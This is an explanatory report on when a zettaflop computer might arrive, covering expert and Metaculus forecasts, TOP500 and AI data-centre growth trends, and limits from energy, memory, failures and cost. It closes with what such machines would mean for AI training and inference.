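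The most recent of these expert forecasts also gives the latest arrival date. In *Zetta-what and Zetta-how*, Kaplan (2025) put a traditional 64-bit zettaflop at least 15 years away, so 2040 or later, unless some technology makes a sudden jump. Kaplan, who works at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which supplied the Cray platform for all three American exascale machines, argued that the industry's effort is moving away from 64-bit arithmetic and that a machine with more processors will break down more often. He was more optimistic about mixed precision because the trend on HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision variant of Linpack, pointed to an "effective" zettaflop by 2032. Performance would have to double every 1.1 years from El Capitan's 16.7 exaflops to get there by the end of that year.

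Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus have been slightly more optimistic. In *When will the first zetta-FLOPS performer appear?* (Tamay, 2021), 30 forecasters had a combined estimate of May 2033 on one date and April 2034 on another. A related question about "zettascale computing" has an estimate of November 2036, with a range from 2033 to 2040. The answer depends on the number format, which neither title specifies. If peak 8-bit speed counted, the answer would be 2026.

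Metaculus resolved an older question, *When will the first exaflop performer appear?* (Greg, 2017), as 30 May 2022, the day TOP500 announced Frontier's score. A zettaflop question may follow the same rule, which would require double precision on Linpack. When the exaflop question closed at the end of 2018, the forecast was August 2020, about 20 months away, but the actual wait was 41 months. That error is a reason to be cautious about zettaflop forecasts.

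The table shows how quickly the record would have to double, starting from LineShine's score in June 2026, for each double-precision forecast to come true. If a forecast gives only a year, the calculation uses the middle of that year. The Metaculus rows assume that the questions refer to double precision.

| Forecast | Made in | Zettaflop expected | Years per doubling needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues (peak speed) | 2018 | 2035 | 1.1 |
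| Gelsinger, Intel | 2021 | 2027 | 0.1 |
| Su, AMD | 2023 | about 2035 | 1.0 |
| Stevens, Argonne | 2023 | 2035 at the earliest | 1.0 or more |
| Kaplan, HPE | 2025 | 2040 or later | 1.6 or more |
| Metaculus, Tamay's question | ongoing | 2033 to 2034 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Metaculus, sister question | ongoing | November 2036 | 1.2 |

### Extending the TOP500 record

As a check on which of these paces is realistic, the next table applies doubling times from different periods of the TOP500's history to LineShine's score.

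| Period measured | Years per doubling | Zettaflop on Linpack |
|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red to Roadrunner, 1997–2008 | 1.1 | 2036 |
| Su's long-run figure | 1.2 | 2037 |
| Roadrunner to Frontier, 2008–2022 | 1.4 | 2039 |
| Sum of all 500 machines, 2020–2026 | 2.0 | 2044 |
| Fugaku to LineShine, 2020–2026 | 2.4 | 2048 |
| Frontier to LineShine, 2022–2026 | 4.0 | 2062 |

At Su's doubling time of 1.2 years, the record would now reach a zettaflop in 2037 instead of 2035, because it has fallen behind the trend. If Frontier's score had kept doubling at that rate, the leading machine in June 2026 would have reached about 11 exaflops, five times LineShine's score. To reach a zettaflop in 2035, the record would now have to double every year, which is faster than it grew even between 1997 and 2008.

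The forecast of the early 2060s is probably too pessimistic. The record moves in jumps, and Frontier's score was 2.5 times that of Fugaku, the previous leader. Progress looks slow when measured from just after a big jump. Starting from Fugaku in November 2020 instead brings the forecast date forward by 14 years.

The combined speed of all 500 machines is a smoother measure. It was 2.43 exaflops in November 2020, according to TOP500 (2020), and 19.57 exaflops six years later, so it doubled every two years on average, though unevenly. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) shows that it rose by a quarter in the six months to June 2026, and LineShine's score equals almost 60% of that rise. Over the next six months it grew by only 4.4%.

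If growth continues at its 2020s pace, the first double-precision zettaflop computer would arrive in the 2040s. For it to arrive in the 2030s, growth would have to return to roughly its pace before 2022.

### Why the record slowed

Supercomputer performance has never grown as steadily as the argument from trends assumes. According to The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm*, the TOP500's performance curve began to flatten in 2008 because Dennard scaling ended. Under Dennard scaling, the power each transistor used fell in proportion to its size, so chip makers could pack in more transistors and run them faster without producing more heat. Once that stopped holding, extra speed required extra power.

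Another cause of the recent slowdown, according to TOP500, is the AI boom, which has made memory and other components hard to get (ITPro). At the end of 2025, five American cloud and internet companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing capacity. The November 2026 TOP500 list has only 27 new machines, down from 45 a year earlier and "the lowest number ever recorded by a wide margin" (TOP500, 2026). The top ten did not change, and the largest newcomer, Hanggang in South Korea, entered in 12th place with 0.34 exaflops. TOP500 still does not think technical progress has slowed.

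Large gains can come soon after a list with few new entries. The November 2020 list also had the fewest new entries of any list up to then, and Frontier more than doubled the top score eighteen months later. The lower ranks are still improving too. The 50th-ranked machine in November 2026 was 12% faster than June's, according to Tom's Hardware.

The list is also incomplete. China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois don't submit results, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025). LineShine had no earlier listing when it became the first Chinese machine to lead the list since 2017. Other fast machines may well exist that nobody has announced, but even one ten times as fast as LineShine would be 5.5 doublings short of a zettaflop.

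Chips are a more serious obstacle, because the trend depends on them getting faster at double precision (FP64), and Nvidia's have been getting slower. A peak of one zettaflop in native FP64 would take about 15 million H200s, or 30 million of the newer Rubins. Dongarra, Reed and Gannon show in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, rose from 4.8 terabytes a second on the H200 to 22 on Rubin. That helps simulations that are limited by memory, but it doesn't bring a Linpack zettaflop any closer.

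Dongarra and his co-authors attribute the turn away from double precision to a change in who buys the hardware. Scientific laboratories used to buy the earliest and largest systems, which let them influence the design. The laboratories can no longer afford to, at least under the way governments now buy computers, and Dongarra's group calls scientific computing "a specialized, policy-driven niche" that depends on products made for larger markets. Chip makers have little reason to design for a small group of scientists when AI customers bring in most of the revenue. Some of the best AI hardware isn't for sale. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own chips, and often only their own teams and a few partners can use the newest ones.

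A double-precision zettaflop computer has no obvious buyer. An AI company wouldn't need one, and a government would have to order chips that commercial buyers aren't asking for. Dongarra and his co-authors want a national "moonshot" to cut the energy needed for each validated scientific result to about a hundredth of its present level, using better algorithms, less movement of data and a mixture of simulation and AI. They consider peak FLOP/s a poor measure of progress. Feldman thought in 2018 that by 2035 machine learning might have taken over so much 64-bit work that the zetta label would make little sense.

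Published government plans also suggest slow progress. FugakuNEXT, Japan's flagship for about 2030, has a minimum target of 3 exaflops in FP64, only slightly above LineShine's peak. In Metaculus' *What will the performance be of the top-performing supercomputer* (2021), 53 forecasters gave a much higher median of 49.9 exaflops for the leading score on the June 2030 list, with the middle half of the forecasts between 20 and 114. The question closed in March 2025, before LineShine appeared. To reach 49.9 exaflops by June 2030, the record would now have to double every eleven months. Even reaching 20 exaflops would require a return to roughly Su's doubling time of 1.2 years. A doubling every four years would give 4.4 exaflops.

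### Forecasts for AI machines

Extrapolating from trends has worked much better for AI machines, because their buyers kept spending more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* is the most detailed study of this growth. Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues collected public data on 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025, mainly from company announcements, TOP500 entries and records of which computers had trained notable AI models. To be included, a system had to be on a single campus, contain chips suited to AI training and be at least 1% as fast as the leading machine at the time.

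The team then narrowed the data to 389 systems that were operating and well documented. From these it picked the 57 that had ranked among the world's ten fastest at 16-bit precision when they started up, and fitted an exponential curve to their performance. Performance grew 2.5 times a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 2.7), doubling every nine months. The number of chips per machine and the speed of each chip contributed equally, each growing about 1.6 times a year. The performance of leading company machines grew 2.7 times a year, and that of leading public machines 1.9 times.

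If the trend continued, the leading machine of June 2030 would reach 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or 20 zettaflops. The team thought companies could probably find the two million chips and $200 billion this would take, but doubted that one site could get the nine gigawatts of power. One weakness is that the sample covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity and about half of the machines behind the 25 largest training runs.

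Computing power has grown faster than the trend of 2.5 times a year since March 2025, when the leading machine was the original Colossus, at 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Growth at the trend rate would have given roughly 9 × 10^20 by November 2026. Colossus 2 had a 16-bit peak of about 1.46 × 10^21 that month, about 60% more. The trend put the first 16-bit zettaflop machine around December 2026, but Colossus 2 reached that level in June 2026.

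The forecast was therefore about six months too slow if Colossus 2 counts as one machine. It probably does under the study's definition, because a single campus is enough. Under a stricter rule, the forecast was too fast, because the largest single batch of chips in SpaceX's filing has a 16-bit peak of about 0.55 zettaflop, well below the trend.

Epoch AI later found faster growth when it tracked only the largest data centre at each moment, rather than the ten leading machines. A curve fitted to about ten records from August 2024 to May 2026 shows peak 8-bit speed growing 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months.

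With so few points, an error in one could noticeably affect the fitted growth rate. Epoch AI expects 80% of its capacity estimates for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth, and 80% of its dates to be within three months. To test the effect of such errors, it randomly altered the data 1,000 times, each time picking out the record holders again and refitting the curve. The resulting growth rates ranged from 2.3 times a year at the 5th percentile to 5.1 at the 95th. Epoch AI calls this range illustrative and warns against treating it as a true confidence interval. Pilz's 2.5 is inside the range, so the two studies may not disagree. The later study also covers a shorter period, entirely within the AI spending boom.

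Epoch AI's curve, extended to late November 2026, gives about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.475 million that Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 that month. The curve uses no data from after May, so it has passed one early check, though only against a single estimate from the same organisation.

Forecasts of the next few steps rely less on extrapolating trends, because construction has already begun on many of the sites. The table gives Epoch AI's mid-2026 projections for the largest sites due by April 2028.

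| Site | Owner | Projected date | Millions of H100-equivalents | Zettaflops at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodnight | Google | October 2027 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Crusoe Abilene Expansion | Microsoft | November 2027 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | – | November 2027 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Hyperion | Meta | January 2028 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | January 2028 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | March 2028 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
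| Fort Wayne | Google | April 2028 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Epoch AI expected no site to overtake Colossus 2 by much until the second half of 2027. Colossus 2 kept growing, from about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in June to 1.475 million in November. Going from 1.475 million to Hyperion's 3.7 million in January 2028 would mean growth of 2.3 times a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI considers delays more likely than early openings, but existing sites can expand, as Colossus 2 did.

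The forecast for 2030 now looks easier to meet than it did in 2025. Starting from Colossus 2, computing power at the leading site needs to grow only 2.1-fold a year to reach 20 zettaflops at 16 bits by June 2030. If it keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will reach about 100 zettaflops by then.

Growth on that scale would also bring a double-precision zettaflop much closer, if emulation counts. On Rubin chips, an emulated zettaflop would take about 30 times the 8-bit capacity of Colossus 2. A single site would reach that capacity in late 2029 if it grew 3.3-fold a year, or at the end of 2030 if it grew 2.3-fold a year.

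## What limits larger classical computers

Classical computers can keep getting larger only if builders can find enough electricity, buy the parts, keep the chips supplied with data, and keep a huge machine running while its parts fail.

### Energy per operation

LineShine delivers 52 gigaflops per watt in double precision, according to TOP500. At that efficiency, a zettaflop computer would draw 19 gigawatts, the output of about 19 large nuclear reactors. KAIROS, a machine at the University of Toulouse, leads the efficiency ranking with 73.3 gigaflops per watt, according to NVIDIA. A zettaflop computer with KAIROS's efficiency would draw 13.6 gigawatts.

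Low-precision arithmetic takes far less power. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts of power for its computing hardware and about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in early November 2026. That works out to 430 megawatts per peak zettaflop at 8 bits.

Tom's Hardware's *AMD says zettascale supercomputers will need half a gigawatt to operate* reports that AMD projects a zettaflop machine around 2035, based on an efficiency of 2,140 gigaflops per watt. At that efficiency, a double-precision zettaflop would need about 470 megawatts. The projection assumes that efficiency doubles every 2.2 years. At that pace, the required 29-fold improvement over KAIROS would take until 2037, so the projection already looks late. The top-ranked machines have not become more efficient lately. Frontier, which opened in 2022, delivers 55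 gigaflops per watt, slightly more than LineShine, based on the scores and power figures that Tom's Hardware lists.

A chip uses most of its energy charging and discharging transistors and the wires between them. This energy is proportional to the wires' capacitance (how much charge they store per volt) and to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage would cut the energy to a quarter. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines how far each factor could fall. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. Some circuit studies put the best voltage near 0.2 volts, because below that the transistors leak more energy than the lower voltage saves. Capacitance per centimetre of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Removing overhead could also save energy, since the H100 seems to use about ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation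 as a bare multiplier needs.

Ho and colleagues set a plausible range for each factor and drew random values from those ranges to calculate the efficiency limit for conventional silicon. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, and one standard deviation is about a factor of five either way. If the energy per operation grows with the square of a number's width in bits, the limit at 16 bits is 207 times the H100's efficiency. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that leading AI machines become 1.34 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a 207-fold gain takes 18 years.

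On the same assumption, the limit for double precision would be about 18,000 gigaflops per watt, or 55 megawatts for a zettaflop. AMD's projection is well within that limit. But the estimate mostly covers the energy used by wires inside the arithmetic unit and leaves out the energy needed to move data to and from memory, so a real machine would be less efficient.

Thermodynamics sets a much lower minimum energy. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Switching a gate in a present-day chip takes at least 10^-16 joules, about 35,000 times as much. Engineers can't close the whole gap with ordinary circuits, because a bit needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the minimum energy to be reliable. Reversible circuits, which recover the energy in their charge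 instead of losing it as heat, could in principle go below the minimum, but they would require very different chips.

### Moving data

Fetching numbers from memory takes more energy than multiplying them. On 7-nanometre chips, multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 1.31 picojoules, according to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026). Fetching 64 bits takes 7.5 picojoules from a small memory on the chip, 350 from HBM2, a type of stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside AI chips, and 1,300 from ordinary memory modules.

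The difference comes mainly from distance. To send a bit, a chip has to charge the whole length of a wire, and shrinking the transistors does not much reduce the energy this takes. In figures collected by Ho and colleagues, sending one bit across a chip takes 0.6 picojoules, so moving a 16-bit number that far takes about 10, while an operation on it takes 0.15. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives older figures for 45-nanometre chips, on which arithmetic took up to 3.7 picojoules and fetching data from off the chip took 1,300 to 2,600. Since then, the energy needed for arithmetic has fallen by a factor of about three, and the energy needed for a fetch by a factor of two at most.

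HBM3e, a newer generation, uses 3.44 picojoules per bit, according to *RPU* (2026), or 220 picojoules per 64-bit number. A zettaflop computer that fetched one 64-bit number for every operation would need 220 gigawatts for its memory alone. AMD's projection allows only 0.47 picojoules per operation in total, so a program would have to use each number about 470 times before fetching another.

Some programs can reuse each number many times after fetching it. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 takes two billion operations on two million numbers, so the chip can use each number it fetches in a thousand operations if it has room to keep it. Adding two lists takes one operation for every two numbers, and the chip never uses any of them again. Linpack and AI training are mostly like matrix multiplication, while many simulations are closer to adding lists.

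The same imbalance limits speed. A typical AI chip has to do about 300 16-bit operations for every byte it fetches, or its arithmetic units sit idle, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The gap is still growing for 8-bit arithmetic, which became 8.8 times faster from Nvidia's H200 to Rubin while memory bandwidth increased 4.6 times. This raised the number of operations needed per byte from about 410 to 800. Liao and colleagues reported in 2018 that processors had improved by 55% a year over two decades and memory access by 10%. Over twenty years, those rates compound to a gap of about 950 times.

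Bandwidth between chips has also grown more slowly than computing speed. Liao and colleagues calculated that each node of Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer, could send 0.037 bits for every operation it performed. Oracle's H200 clusters provide about 0.8 terabits a second per chip, which is 0.012 bits per double-precision operation and 0.0008 bits per 16-bit operation.

Engineers can shorten the wires or send fewer bits. *RPU* proposes a smaller memory stack that would use 1.45 picojoules per bit, though it would cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers cuts the traffic by a factor of eight, but only for programs that tolerate the lost precision.

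### Failures and checkpoints

The more parts a machine has, the more often one of them fails, even if each part is very reliable. If parts fail independently, the average time between failures is one part's average lifetime divided by the number of parts. For example, if a network link lasts five years (43,800 hours) on average, a machine with 100,000 links will have a link failure about every 26 minutes. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate of under half an hour. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, checked the rule against 11 months of records from two Meta clusters and found that it held for jobs of up to about 4,000 chips.

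Meta's Llama 3 training job ran on 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). That is one interruption for about every 51,000 chip-hours. At the same rate, a job on a million chips would be interrupted about every three minutes.

| Source of the failure rate | Chip-hours per failure | Time between failures, 100,000 chips | Time between failures, 1 million chips |
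|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 training | 51,000 | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Meta job on about 32,000 chips | 83,000 | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Projection from Meta's research clusters | 31,000 | 18 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

The second row assumes eight chips per server and uses a rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). The third row uses a projection, also reported in *Unix Tools*, that a job on 131,072 chips would fail every 14 minutes.

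A machine built from faster chips needs fewer of them, so it fails less often. At the Llama 3 failure rate, an 8-bit zettaflop machine built from about 57,000 Rubins would fail about once an hour, and a native double-precision one built from 15 million H200s would fail every 12 seconds.

A job regularly saves a copy of its state, called a checkpoint, so that it doesn't have to start again from the beginning after a failure. Saving more often takes more time but leaves less work to redo. Suppose each save takes s seconds, the job saves every T seconds and a failure comes every M seconds. The share of time lost is about s/T for saving plus T/(2M) for redone work, because a failure comes on average halfway between two saves. The loss is smallest when T = √(2sM), a result that *SPARe* (2026) credits to Young and Daly.

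If each save takes five seconds and failures are three hours apart, as in the Llama 3 job, the job should save about every five and a half minutes and would lose 3% of its time. If failures were three minutes apart, it should save every 42 seconds and would lose 24%. Losses can be higher in practice because saves don't always use the storage system's full speed. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) found that saving a checkpoint on a cluster of 504 chips used only 16% of the storage system's maximum write speed.

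Neither loss includes the time spent restarting, which is the bigger problem at large scale. In ordinary training every chip has to be working, so one failure stops them all. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting took up to 10 minutes on about 100,000 chips. Reconnecting the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. If a failure comes every 18 minutes and each restart takes 10, the job does useful work only 44% of the time. With a million chips and a failure every three minutes, the next failure would come before the job finished restarting.

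Meta's solution is to divide the chips into groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group drops out for repair while the others continue. The team tried this on 98,000 H100s in 12 groups and calculated that useful time would rise to 80% if each failure stopped all training for three minutes. In the test, training stopped for about three minutes when a group failed and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined, which would give 72%. The team later found fixes for part of the delay but had not yet rerun the test.

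The 44% may also be too low. It is based on 18 minutes between failures, which matches the projection from Meta's older research clusters. The failure rate of Meta's 32,000-chip job implies 50 minutes, which would leave 80% of the time for useful work even with an ordinary restart. For a million chips, though, even a three-minute stoppage is too long, and the whole recovery process would have to take seconds.

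Some failures give no warning. In the 32,000-chip job, wrong or invalid numbers caused 37 interruptions, which the team traced to seven machines in investigations that took hours to days.

### Power, chips, memory and money

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected a 20-zettaflop AI machine for June 2030 and estimated that it would need nine gigawatts. At Colossus 2's present efficiency, it would need 17 gigawatts. If efficiency keeps improving by a factor of 1.34 each year, about six gigawatts should be enough. The table compares what such a machine would need with what is available now.

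| Limit | Latest level | Needed for the 2030 machine | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1.04 gigawatts | 6 to 9 gigawatts | 1 to 3.6 years to build the first gigawatt |
| Advanced logic chips | AI takes about 11% of world capacity | about 2 million chips | 2 years to upgrade a factory, 4 to 5 to build one |
| High-bandwidth memory | sold out | about 600 petabytes | shortage likely through 2027 |
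| Money | nearly $1 trillion a year worldwide | $260 billion to $400 billion | depends on investors |

Amazon's New Carlisle data center has the most power today. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have 2.26 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI. Power at a single site would then have to grow about three- or fourfold over the next two years. The difficulty is getting gigawatts delivered to one place in time, not the price of electricity. Ho and colleagues calculated that the electricity to run an H100 for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price in 2023.

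Memory is likely to be the tighter limit through 2027. Advanced packaging, which joins memory to logic, held up production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Memory then ran short, and by the end of 2025 it made up two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new memory production lines. The memory estimate in the table assumes 288 gigabytes per chip, as on Nvidia's B300. Logic has been easier to get because AI companies can outbid phone and PC makers, but getting more this way will be harder as AI takes a larger share of the newest factories' output.

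The cost estimate uses Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, from *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A 2030 machine would cost a quarter to two-fifths of what the world now spends on AI data centres and chips in a year, which is a lot for one site but feasible. A native double-precision machine would need 15 million H200s, which would cost $450 billion at the H100's 2023 price of $30,000 each.

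### Training across several sites

A company that can't get six gigawatts in one place may be able to get two gigawatts in each of three places. This works if the sites rarely need to communicate. In the kind of training Meta used, each group of chips processes its own data and then shares its gradients, the proposed changes to the model's parameters, once per step, or about every 20 seconds.

The gradients of a model with two trillion parameters take up four terabytes at 16 bits each. If two sites each combine their own gradients first, each has to send the other about four terabytes per step. Sending that in 20 seconds requires 1.6 terabits a second, only as much as the network connections of two chips in Oracle's H200 cluster. In practice the exchange has to fit into part of the step, so the link should be several times faster. The distance between the sites hardly matters, because a signal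 takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre and back, and this delay occurs only once per step.

If the sites had to share the work on each layer of the model, a thousand exchanges per step would add 10 seconds of waiting. Even within Meta's cluster, messages between neighbouring buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack, and the chips could send 2.8 times as much traffic as the links between buildings can carry. Salpekar and colleagues therefore kept each group of chips inside one building and sent only gradients between buildings. The chips ran as fast as they did without the new recovery system.

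Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, and OpenAI has done the same with GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. The distance between clusters would slow Linpack much more because its processors keep exchanging results. Splitting a job across clusters also doesn't increase the supply of chips, memory or money.

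### Whether growth will slow

The best argument for a slowdown is cost. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's grew threefold that year. OpenAI and Anthropic could outgrow the industry because together they used only 15 to 20% of the total. At those rates, their share would reach about 80% within five years. After that, growing fourfold a year would require the whole industry's spending to more than double annually. Only a great economic boom could pay for that, because spending that doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or 7 to 8% of today's world output.

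Bigger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Investors want to see returns before they pay for the next step, so the delays add up. A trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030 if the trend continued, but around 2035 on this estimate.

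So far the delays are less clear than the estimate suggests. That analysis projected that Meta's Hyperion would pass 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's November 2026 figures put it at 1.6 gigawatts in 2028. Fairwater's completion date, however, has slipped from September 2027 to mid-2028. The original Colossus took 122 days to build. Demand hasn't run out either. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that use of AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them.

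Growth seems likely to continue until 2028 because many of the sites are already under construction. After that, it depends on whether AI revenue can support spending in the trillions. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would add more and better chips each year, so a slowdown would mostly delay the larger machines. If the leading site's computing power grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year after Hyperion's projected 7.3 zettaflops at 8 bits in January 2028, the machine projected for 2030 would arrive in early 2032, and an emulated double-precision zettaflop would arrive in 2034.

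## What zettaflop computers do for AI

AI companies use their computers mainly to train models and to run the trained models, which is called inference. Training has a model predict text and adjusts its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. Simple formulas give the amount of arithmetic that training and inference each need, and from that we can calculate how long they would take on a zettaflop computer.

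### Training a model

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. When the model processes a token, each parameter is used in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The software then works back through the model to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models N includes only the parameters used.

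Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports utilisation of 38 to 43%. At 40% utilisation, a zettaflop computer would sustain 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s and could repeat this training run in 26 hours, while Meta's 16,384 H100s would need 68 days.

The same zettaflop computer does 10^26 operations in just under three days and 3.5 × 10^27 in 100 days. A hundred days is a realistic length for a big run. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

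*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that, for a fixed number of training operations, a model predicts best when it is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The table applies that ratio to a zettaflop computer at 40% utilisation.

| Time | Operations | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 days | 10^26 | 0.9 trillion | 18 trillion |
| 29 days | 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion |
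| 100 days | 3.5 × 10^27 | 5.4 trillion | 107 trillion |

These times assume that the site reaches one zettaflop in the number format used for training. If it reaches one zettaflop at 8 bits, training at 16 bits would take twice as long.

### Running many copies

Inference does not update the model's parameters, so it takes only about 2 × N operations per token, where N is the number of active parameters. A model with a trillion active parameters needs 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so a zettaflop computer at 40% utilisation could in principle produce 200 million tokens a second.

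Writing a reply keeps chips much less busy than that. The computer has to read every active parameter from memory for each token it produces. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and is used in two operations per token, or one operation per byte. Keeping a chip busy takes about 300 operations per byte, so each reading of the parameters would have to serve about 300 users at once. The computer also keeps a record of each conversation in memory, and users can't share these records.

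At 10% utilisation, the output falls to 50 million tokens a second. If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, several times faster than most people read, the computer can run a million copies. It could run only about 185,000 copies of the 5.4-trillion-parameter model it had trained in 100 days.

Inference soon uses more computing than training did. Each token takes six FLOP per parameter in training and two in inference, so the totals are equal once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on. For the 10^26 FLOP model in the table, a zettaflop computer at 10% utilisation would reach that point in 12 days. A company that expects many users therefore has a reason to train a smaller model, with more tokens per parameter than Hoffmann's ratio. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 38 tokens per parameter.

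### Why companies divide their computers

Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A 10^27 FLOP training run would have used around half of them for three months, and Josh You told Transformer that this "would be pretty irresponsible". OpenAI needed the chips to serve its users and to run experiments, which are smaller training runs that researchers use to test ideas. Transformer cites an estimate that serving users, known as inference, accounts for 44% of the company's computing.

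A final training run now takes up much less of a big company's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, which is 3.4 zettaflops at 8-bit precision. That fleet could do 4 × 10^28 operations in a year at 40% utilisation. A training run of 10^26 operations would use 0.25% of that.

AI companies don't publish how they actually divide their computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose this and let an independent auditor check the figures. The paper's sample disclosure puts 64% into research that makes models more capable and 19% into serving customers, but these figures are illustrative.

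### Whether more computing means better AI

The usual case for building larger machines is that bigger training runs predictably produce better models, that enough data exists for them, and that developers are short of computing power.

The predictability comes from scaling laws. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls by about 11% for each tenfold increase in computing. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a more detailed formula:

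loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 stands for the part of text that no model can predict. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. The formula gives a loss of 1.80 for the three-day model in the table above and 1.76 for the 100-day model. With 35 times as much computing, the avoidable part of the loss falls by about two-fifths, from 0.11 to 0.07. Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to far smaller models, so these figures are rough.

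It is harder to predict what a lower loss will enable a model to do. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says the company's models began producing groundbreaking mathematical results once their loss on OpenAI's own code fell to about 0.76. He stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

Models with the same loss can also differ greatly in ability. The table gives figures for four OpenAI models from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data published by Anthropic. The capability score comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

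| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The loss reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI then trained its reasoning models, o1 and o3, with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four because of its larger pretraining run, yet it scored below both o1 and o3.

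Reinforcement learning also seems to matter a great deal for the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared openly available reasoning models that had the same pretraining loss. Their scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models (95% interval 35 to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models.

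A scaling law for pretraining therefore can't predict how capable models trained on a zettaflop computer will be. Computing still matters, because reinforcement learning needs a lot of it to generate the attempts.

Data is sufficient for now. The 100-day run needs 107 trillion tokens, and *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on 300 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10^28 operations, or 100 days on a computer of nearly 8 zettaflops. Meta's Hyperion should be almost that big in January 2028. Developers can also use computing to produce more data, by having models write training text or practise on problems with checkable answers.

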